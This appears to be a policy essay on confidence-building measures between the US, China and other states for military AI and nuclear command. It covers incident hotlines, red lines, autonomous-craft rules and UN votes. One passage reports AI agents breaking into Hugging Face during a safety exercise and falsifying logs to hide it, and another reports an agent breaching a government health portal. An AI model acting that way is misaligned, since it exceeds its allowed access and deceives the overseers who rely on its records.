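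A bilateral agreement needs the consent of only two governments, which matters a good deal while Donald Trump is president. He told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. But two months earlier he had agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a line for AI incidents.

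### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That July, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) called a formal pact to keep humans in the loop of nuclear command "highly implausible", because the two countries were at different stages with military AI and did not understand each other well enough.

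The forecast was right about the form of the outcome but too pessimistic about its substance. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting, though neither signed anything. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, stresses that the statement is narrow because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not AI in the rest of nuclear command.

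Trump's officials created their own format for talks with China. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال* (2026), on the Arabic-language site Arab48. Those examples suggest that he was thinking more about these risks than about warships or missiles.

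The visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments promised a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

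The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious when only one government reports what both have agreed.

On the day the presidents met, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. He could still accept the channel because, as Lonergan points out, the arrangements would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them. She adds that they have no means of verification or enforcement, and for these reasons she judges them as CBMs, not arms control.

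Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work.

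| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI incidents"; AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |

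Bessent's statements are inconsistent. He also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which, read literally, would cover a drone choosing which patrol boat to follow. His statement about major operations would exclude the drone, along with most of the small encounters that could start a war by mistake, and nobody has said what counts as major. A nuclear launch surely does, so the Shenzhen understanding overlaps with the Lima sentence on any reading. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who watches a machine carry out its plan is involved in some sense.

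The Chinese phrase has the opposite weakness. It covers all AI, civilian and military, and so commits the Chinese armed forces to no specific practice. Two commanders could follow different practices and each believe he was doing what his president had agreed to.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel exist yet

As of 5 December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had suggested in September that the fact sheet referred to that meeting. If so, the November exchange took place, but AI was only one of several subjects in a conversation of about an hour. If the two texts instead referred to officials working through an agenda, there is no public sign that those talks happened on time.

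The channel does not seem to work yet either. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. But the article reported that they were still establishing the channel. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, said that the two countries should settle the details of the channel in the coming days. No announcement since then suggests that officials in either capital can use it. Trump and Xi have another chance to complete it in December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

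### What would set off a call

Within hours of the White House announcement, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described to VOA what the governments would have to do:

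1. Each would require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it.
2. The two would agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each would assign technical staff to the job, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator.

The domestic reporting duty comes first because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent like that entered a Chinese military network, the company might be the only party able to explain the intrusion. But a law for companies would not cover a government's own cyber command, where the crisis between A and B began.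 The armed forces would need a matching duty to report to whoever runs the channel.

Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds would produce different results in the crisis between A and B, where A's agent had broken into B's military network but the only visible damage was two slow links. Under Triolo's threshold, A should have called B as soon as it knew about the break-in, whereas Chan's would have allowed A to keep quiet until the missiles were already moving.

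If the threshold is so low that every stray agent leads to an urgent call, the people who answer will stop treating the calls as urgent. The governments could avoid this by reporting ordinary break-ins in writing within a few days and using the telephone only for incidents involving military networks. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

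She distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government may not know at first which it is facing, so the agreed message format needs to let it say that it is still finding out. The format also needs to protect secrets. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but only if both sides trust it with sensitive information. A first message could give the time, the network affected and whether the sender can stop the agent, without explaining how the agent got in.

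Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council, doubts that the United States and China can cooperate much beyond this. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks.

### Red lines around nuclear command

Some of the most specific proposals come from a Track II dialogue, in which US and Chinese experts meet without speaking for their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run the dialogue since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Shortly before the September summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose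 nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes what each of them proposes.

Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes barring AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and he wants a military hotline for AI incidents, separate from any civilian line.

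As The Straits Times describes them, these rules govern who may order an attack on nuclear command but do not forbid the attack itself. They would make B's missiles no safer from a deliberate strike. They would, however, push A to control its agents closely, since an agent that entered B's nuclear network and did damage there would put A in breach regardless of what its commanders had intended.

They could also mislead B. If B trusts A to keep the rule, an AI agent in B's nuclear network looks like one that a human in A chose to send. That is the most frightening explanation, and in the crisis between A and B it would have been wrong. Such a red line therefore needs a hotline as well. Jiang's hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other side treated it as an act of state.

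Espionage is harder to deal with. If A's agent only reads B's traffic, A could say it had kept the rule because the agent attacked nothing, but B would see an intruder with the access needed to cut the links. A promise to keep AI agents out of these networks altogether would cover espionage too, but the intelligence services would have to give up something they value.

Two states that agree not to attack certain systems also need to know which systems are covered. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992. Reactors are hard to hide, so listing them gives away little, but a list of the networks that carry launch orders would help an attacker find targets. A state might be willing to describe its networks to a rival in general terms, or to say that a particular air-defence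 system is off limits without explaining why, but it would do so only in a private conversation with that rival.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The dialogue had tried to write a common glossary of AI terms, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that it still had no agreed version six years after it began. The Chinese participants had started to explain what they meant by meaningful human control, while the Americans did not use the term. Officials will not find it easy to agree on a definition if experts who can't bind anyone are unable to settle a vocabulary in private.

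Two governments may not need to agree on the whole vocabulary. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, also in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, favours starting with a ranking of risks, which Sisson had suggested. The governments could agree that AI agents in nuclear command networks top the ranking while disagreeing about target recognition on a tank.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. According to The Straits Times, China handles AI in its foreign ministry's arms control department, which also deals with nuclear weapons, while the United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The US official who has spoken most about the new channel is the Treasury secretary. A Chinese arms control official who wanted to discuss nuclear command would have no obvious American counterpart.

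### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

In the 2021 CNAS study, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would cover encounters with uncrewed ships, which red lines around networks would not. According to CNAS, drones have already been part of escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. CNAS warns that a government that sends autonomous craft into a crisis has in effect committed itself to a course of action in advance, because the craft will follow their programming whatever happens.

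The same rigidity could make an agreement easier to keep. A bored or angry captain may ignore a rule about safe distances, but software that contains the rule will apply it on every patrol. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a draft. The hazards that CNAS describes, together with the measures in its 2024 study of drones, suggest rules along these lines:

1. **Every autonomous craft shows an agreed light and radio signal.** A captain who hails it then knows that no person may answer. Because a craft can switch between remote control and autonomy during a voyage, the signal should mean only that it may be acting alone.
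2. **It keeps a fixed distance from crewed ships and makes no mock attacks.** Programmers can enter the distance as a number. Rival captains will soon work the number out, though, and could use it to herd the craft out of a strait.
3. **It fires only if fired upon.** The two sides also settle how it may respond to ramming, jamming or capture.
4. **If it loses contact with its operators, it holds fire, broadcasts a warning and heads for an agreed area.** The other side then knows that nobody is giving it orders. The drawback is that anyone with a jammer could send a patrol home.
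5. **Whoever finds a disabled craft reports it and gives it back.** Otherwise jamming a craft would also be a cheap way to acquire its software.
6. **No uncrewed craft carries nuclear weapons.** Washington and Beijing might accept this fairly easily. Moscow would not, because it has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, so a rule that suits one pair of rivals could sink an agreement among three.
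7. **Officers from both sides meet every year to go through the encounters and amend the rules.** They would also tell each other when a software update changes how their craft apply any of them. A navy's habits change slowly, but an update can alter a whole fleet overnight.

Reciprocity would enforce some of these rules better than others. A captain can see whether a drone is showing its light and measure how close it comes, so each side would know quickly if the other had stopped complying with those rules, but a captain can't see what the drone would do if someone shot at it. The agreement would also have to bind China's coast guard and maritime militia, because they do much of the close manoeuvring in the South China Sea and a deal between the two navies alone would miss many of the encounters most likely to go wrong.

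### What happens when the leaders change

The main objection to bilateral agreements is that they depend on the leaders who make them, as Trump inadvertently suggested in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also stresses contact between the two leaders. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he counts three meetings and five telephone calls since Trump returned to office and describes this pattern as the most valuable strategic asset in the relationship.

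The Constitution requires Trump to leave office in January 2029, and the agreement may not outlast his presidency. The Geneva talks depended on an understanding between Biden and Xi and did not continue as a regular forum after Biden left. An expected end date also weakens reciprocity while the agreement is still in force. With the numbers used earlier, A gains by cheating once it expects fewer than five more months of B's compliance. If both governments think the next president will drop the deal, each has a reason to break it first.

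The reply is that leaders can hand the work to people who will remain after they leave office. According to *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September results' attention to working-level talks, military dialogue and crisis management as an attempt to make stability more lasting and institutional, though he thinks personal diplomacy matters too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the two capitals need "a habit of talking".

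A small example comes from trade, where Trump and Xi chartered a joint Board of Trade in May 2026 and put it into operation in September. Its officials first met on 13 November, by video and without either president, and planned a further meeting on agriculture. That first meeting came six months after the charter, so the AI dialogue is not obviously behind schedule. But agricultural trade is a much easier subject than the security of military networks, and the board has not yet been through a change of president.

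Older bilateral routines have survived changes of government and armed conflict. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in Trump's first term and continued through Biden's presidency into Trump's second. It has no official standing, which probably helped, since neither government had to defend it when relations were bad. India and Pakistan's exchange of lists of nuclear installations is better evidence because it is official. It continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and the air strikes of 2019. The exchange takes place on a fixed date and requires little of either side, so a new government would have to make a deliberate effort to stop it.

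Routine working-level contact has limits, particularly with China. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times on the existing military hotline, says China's rigid hierarchy prevents junior officers from taking the initiative with Americans. She says nobody will talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which she thinks may take days or longer. Working-level staff could agree on thresholds, test the line monthly and keep the contact list current, but a duty officer in Beijing would still not have permission to speak.

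The leaders could approve in advance a few messages that officers on both sides may send without asking anyone, such as "we are checking whether this is ours" or "we did not order this and are trying to stop it". Either message could have reached B's officers within the ten minutes they had to decide what the intruder in their network meant.

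## The case for multilateral measures

Even after a message from A, B's officers would still have worried that the intruding agent belonged to a third state. A's denial would not settle the question, since A might also deny sending an agent that was its own. If the agent had strayed out of C, a country with no quarrel with either, B would need C to say so quickly. But C has signed no agreement, has no agreed threshold for reporting such incidents, and may not know whom to call. A multilateral agreement could set that threshold and give C a point of contact.

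### Why two governments may be too few

A nuclear war would kill people in countries that had no part in it. A 2022 study in *Nature Food*, led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University, estimated that soot from burning cities could ruin enough harvests to kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the totals are very uncertain. But many of the people killed would be in states that had no say in any bilateral deal.

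Mexico is one of those states, and it drafted the first United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, accepted at a forum in New York in November that AI might identify threats more accurately. He was concerned, however, that its speed would leave less time to deliberate, and that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complicated software as well as the intentions of other nations.

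AI also spreads more easily than missiles. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned in October 2026 that simpler AI tools would help armed groups as well as states to run sophisticated operations, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. Even among the nine nuclear powers, bilateral agreements would have to cover 36 pairs. Most of those pairs, such as Britain and France, don't need one. But the dangerous pairs overlap, so India, for example, will not accept a limit with Pakistan that leaves it exposed to China.

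Another argument for multilateral measures is that they could establish a shared vocabulary. Some participants at a UNIDIR workshop for diplomats, which Puscas summarises, argued that small groups would settle on local understandings of standards and risk, and that it would be "impossible" to turn these into common ones later. The evidence is mixed. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had no agreed glossary after six years. By contrast, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining those weapons. But that took more than a decade of talks, and a definition of weapons that choose their own targets does not establish what "human control" means in an early-warning centre.

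An agreement among many governments may also outlast the leaders who made it. If the next American president drops an understanding with Xi, it ends, and only one other government is offended. But when sixty governments have endorsed a text, the other fifty-nine can keep it going after an American withdrawal until a later president wants to return. The past two years have begun to show whether they would.

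### Coalitions of the willing

One route governments have tried is to gather willing states and hope that others join later. The United States did this in February 2023 with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Netherlands and South Korea did the same with a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

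| Text | What it asks of states | Support | Nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Test AI systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves | About 60 states | Supporters include the United States, Britain and France; China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea stayed out |
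| The Hague "Call to Action", February 2023 | Write national strategies and principles, keep humans responsible, and go on talking | About 60 states | Supporters include the United States, China, Britain and France; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul "Blueprint for Action", September 2024 | Keep humans in control of every action critical to nuclear decisions, and assess risks before fielding AI | About 60 states | Supporters include the United States, Britain and France; China declined |
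| A Coruña "Pathways to Action", February 2026 | Keep clear chains of command, test systems, train operators, and share information on national oversight where security allows | 35 of the 85 governments present | Supporters include Britain and France; the United States and China declined |

The Political Declaration reads like a good-practice guide for defence ministries. An early version also called on states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, wording that the United States, Britain and France had adopted in 2022. The State Department removed that sentence before opening the declaration for endorsement in November 2023, probably because it saw little point in seeking such a commitment from governments without nuclear weapons. As a result, the largest American-led text on military AI has no specific commitment on nuclear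 weapons. The sentence reappeared in the Seoul blueprint, but by then China had left the group.

For a multilateral CBM, the trend in the last two columns is discouraging. The summits lost China's support after the first meeting and US support after the second, and then the number of supporters fell by almost half. The A Coruña text was more detailed than its predecessors, which may have deterred some governments, but other states plainly found it easier to stay out once the United States had.

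The United States does not seem to have renounced the Political Declaration, which has no expiry date and presumably still stands, but it has stopped promoting it. In late 2025, American diplomats told the UN that their country set the "gold standard" for military AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* cites the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles as proof, but omits the declaration, which some sixty governments had endorsed at American invitation. It also welcomes discussion with other nations outside the UN. Three months later, other nations held such a discussion in A Coruña, but the United States declined to sign the resulting document.

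The fourth REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to the Senegalese news site PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

### Resolution 80/23

The other route is the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote. The Assembly can't bind states, but no group of states can keep a subject off its agenda for long. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on AI in NC3.

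In the resolution, the Assembly:

1. demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons;
2. urges nuclear powers to publish doctrines that affirm this and put it into practice, and to tell "relevant forums" how they do so, as far as their security allows;
3. calls for common understandings and CBMs on the subject;
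4. puts the subject on its own agenda for the autumn of 2026.

The demand for human control over the whole command system goes further than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, because it would include the warning software and the list of options that reach a president. The request that governments publish their doctrines is just as useful, since those doctrines could specify what their promises have left vague.

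The preamble quotes the Lima sentence with approval and urges other states to make "similar explicit declarations". This is a sensible way to connect the two approaches, because two rivals can agree on wording in private and the Assembly can then ask other states to adopt it.

### How the nuclear powers voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and 22 members did not vote. On the same day it adopted a broader resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and one on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted against each resolution and, for the last two, those that abstained. In the table, "did not object" means that a state appears on neither list.

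| State | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons | Objection to 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | The text neglects AI's benefits for nuclear command |
| Britain | Against | Did not object | Did not object | The same |
| France | Against | Did not object | Did not object | The same |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Nuclear powers should discuss it among themselves first |
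| China | Abstained | Did not object | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | Did not object | Did not object | – |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Did not object | Did not object | The text omits risks outside NC3 and differences between nuclear powers' practices |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | – |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against | – |

The three abstentions on resolution 80/23 and the reasons in the last column come from RSIS. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at the Indian think tank ORF, suggests a motive for India. It sees little sign that New Delhi plans to automate its nuclear command soon, but argues that India cannot risk a rigid doctrine with China and Pakistan as neighbours. An abstention fits that position. Israel and North Korea opposed all three resolutions, so their votes are weak evidence of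 their views on nuclear command in particular.

The Western objection has some merit. The preamble spells out only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and does not mention that software might catch a false alarm. Japan and Switzerland, which have no nuclear weapons, made similar criticisms in the Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee. Japan said it had abstained because the text needed to balance risks against opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but said that the text should have shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and that it did not address what ensuring human control involves in the nuclear field. Both explanations are in a machine transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

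Egypt's delegate made the opposite complaint, that Mexico had cut much of the ambition from its draft in search of common ground and the nuclear powers had still not supported it. Mexico's concessions probably won some votes from states in the middle, since Switzerland praised the changes, but they won none from the nuclear powers.

The second column of votes is more encouraging. Five of the nine nuclear powers, including China, raised no objection to a broad UN discussion of military AI, though they resisted one about their own nuclear command.

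### What became of the resolutions

The broader resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend. Delegates considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, but many participants insisted that humans must decide on nuclear use. The delegates largely agreed to keep talking.

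India, which had abstained on resolution 80/23 the year before, told the First Committee on 19 October that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). PressAfrik reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, both insisted on human control, while the United States maintained that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military. The autonomous weapons resolution kept its support. The advocacy coalition Stop Killer Robots published *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, apparently about that autumn's committee vote.

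The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which five of the nuclear powers belong, is the obvious place for them to discuss nuclear command with other states. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* notes. The members therefore agreed no final document and no common position on AI. The failure was not about AI in particular, but it shows how a forum that works by consensus can lose a measure that no member strongly opposes because of a dispute over something else.

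The 75 parties to a different treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, did agree on a statement. On 4 December 2026 they called on nuclear powers to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). All nine nuclear powers boycotted the meeting, and none had accepted the statement. The other conference, which included nuclear powers, produced no text. Together they illustrate the basic trade-off between including the nuclear powers and reaching agreement.

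### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members include the United States, Russia and China. About 100 countries supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this at the conference that ended on 21 November 2026. As a result, the countries agreed to work on possible rules for another two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

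The agreement leaves open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a pessimistic view of it. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, thought governments had only postponed the problem.

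Even a successful outcome would address only some of the problems between nuclear powers. It could help with drones that meet in disputed waters, and a common definition would make an incidents agreement easier to draft. It would not cover warning software, advice to commanders or an AI agent inside a military network, which caused the trouble between A and B.

### UNIDIR's proposals

Most of these debates have been about principles. Puscas went further and drew up a list of CBMs for states to consider, covering AI in international security generally. She sorts CBMs into transparency measures, which provide information, cooperation measures, which get officials working together, and constraint measures, which set limits. The proposals most relevant to nuclear powers are these:

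- **Incident reporting.** States would set up a shared mechanism or database for AI accidents.
- **Talks between militaries.** Officers would meet, perhaps every year, to go through scenarios in which autonomous systems might cause escalation, and would take the results back to their own forces.
- **Publication of testing practices.** Governments would describe how they test AI and what they have learned.
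- **A code of conduct for autonomous weapons.** It would include rules of the road and red lines on where states may deploy them.
- **Joint declarations on high-risk uses.** States would agree not to use AI in particular contexts. Human control over nuclear command would fit here.
- **A UN group of governmental experts.** It would meet regularly to develop further measures.

States could start with a single measure and add others. Puscas observes that governments have adopted constraint measures less often in multilateral processes than in bilateral or regional ones, so the information measures in the first half of this list are more likely to succeed than the constraints in the second half. This limits what a multilateral process can achieve, but information would have helped B a good deal.

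The diplomats at her workshop did not all agree that the UN should lead. Some pointed out that rivals had often negotiated CBMs directly, and that regional bodies had done well with cyber security. Most saw regional and global measures as complementary. They also disagreed about whether the lack of an agreed definition of AI would hinder CBMs. Some thought it need not, citing outer space, where states developed CBMs without ever agreeing on what a space weapon is.

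Cyber security offers the most useful model for the crisis between A and B. UN members have set up a global directory of contact points and discussed exercises to practise using it. If AI incidents had a similar directory, B's officers could send one question to every military cyber command that might own the intruder, and a named official in C would be responsible for answering. A malicious C could still lie, but CBMs are meant to address carelessness, and a careless C would have a quick way to admit responsibility.

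Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but Puscas finds that few do so consistently. Some lack trained staff, while more are unwilling. Others submit forms with mistakes because they rushed or their agencies did not coordinate, and these mistakes can raise the suspicions that the forms were supposed to remove. The questions have also not kept up with the science. These problems would be worse for AI, where a form about testing could quickly go out of date.

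A standing body might keep the questions current and follow up on missing answers. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) draws on the European Union's AI Act to recommend investing in an oversight body focused on information. In October 2026, UNIDIR launched a forum on AI and security, which will work on a lexicon of terms such as "autonomy" and "safety", on responsible conduct by companies, and on misuse by armed groups. A lexicon is a modest start, but B and C would need one to use an incident form.

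### Can a norm restrain states that never accepted it?

No nuclear power voted for resolution 80/23, and only Britain and France are known to have stayed with the willing states through the A Coruña summit. Sceptics conclude that the countries whose behaviour matters have opted out. Supporters of the multilateral route reply that a rule can influence governments that never signed it, because their allies, officers and suppliers come to expect it. For instance, the Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the UN resolution on military AI, are both American allies. A US commander who wants to share targeting software with their forces may have to meet their standards, whatever position the US government took at the UN.

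The best evidence for multilateral measures comes from nuclear testing. The 1996 test ban treaty has never entered into force, but Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, argue that it has made testing taboo, with 187 signatories. India and Pakistan never signed it. Both tested weapons in 1998 and then stopped, and India still describes its moratorium as voluntary and unilateral. The taboo may not be the only reason they stopped, since both countries faced sanctions after their tests and India later had a valuable civil nuclear agreement with Washington to protect. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than changes to warning software, because seismographs around the world record the explosions.

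The same case shows how much damage one leader can do. In the autumn of 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing, and the United States cast the only vote against that year's resolution supporting the treaty. Russia said it would test if the United States did. Bjertén and Varella, who edit a disarmament newsletter and strongly support the taboo, were surprised by how few governments specifically objected. If so few of the other 186 signatories objected to that, they are unlikely to punish a state for quietly putting a language model into its command system.

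The record on AI gives some support to the claim that a broad norm can survive a defection. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that in 2024 the First Committee approved the first resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. The United States voted in favour, as Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, but a year later it voted against. Only Israel and Burundi joined it in opposition, and the full Assembly still produced 167 votes in favour. The A Coruña summit went much worse after the same shift in the American position. The UN process may have held up better because it belonged to no single government and could continue without Washington, or because a UN vote commits a government to very little.

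States can also move the other way. India voted against the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, as the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records. By 2025 it neither opposed nor abstained on the annual text. In October 2026 it made a statement on nuclear decisions, after the Assembly had asked for such declarations. But India had told the same committee a year earlier that human judgement was essential in military AI, so it may only have been restating an existing view.

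RSIS takes the votes as a sign that four of the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty expected the resolution to create pressure, since they opposed it even though it could not bind them. This is plausible for Britain and France, which objected to the nuclear text but not to the broader one. It is less convincing for the United States, which in 2025 also opposed UN texts on outer space and the environment that had passed without a vote in recent years.

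Campaigners claim more direct influence. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the December 2026 conference had affected the governments that boycotted it. Her examples were a new British inquiry into veterans of the country's nuclear tests and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Both happened within about a week of the conference, but neither government has credited it. Compensating victims also does not require a state to change how it runs its nuclear forces.

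Norms are under most strain when states must give up more to keep them. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, then moved to leave it as the threat from Russia grew. A promise that a human will order any nuclear launch requires states to give up very little today. Keeping humans in control of the rest of the command system will require more as militaries add AI to warning and planning, and the nuclear powers have already declined to vote for it.

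## The case that confidence-building measures achieve little

Sceptics argue that governments accept confidence-building measures when nothing is at stake and ignore them once something is. They would therefore have expected the nuclear powers to withhold their votes from resolution 80/23. People who disagree on most other matters make parts of this case, including American advocates of a faster AI build-up and Chinese naval strategists.

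### Cause or symptom

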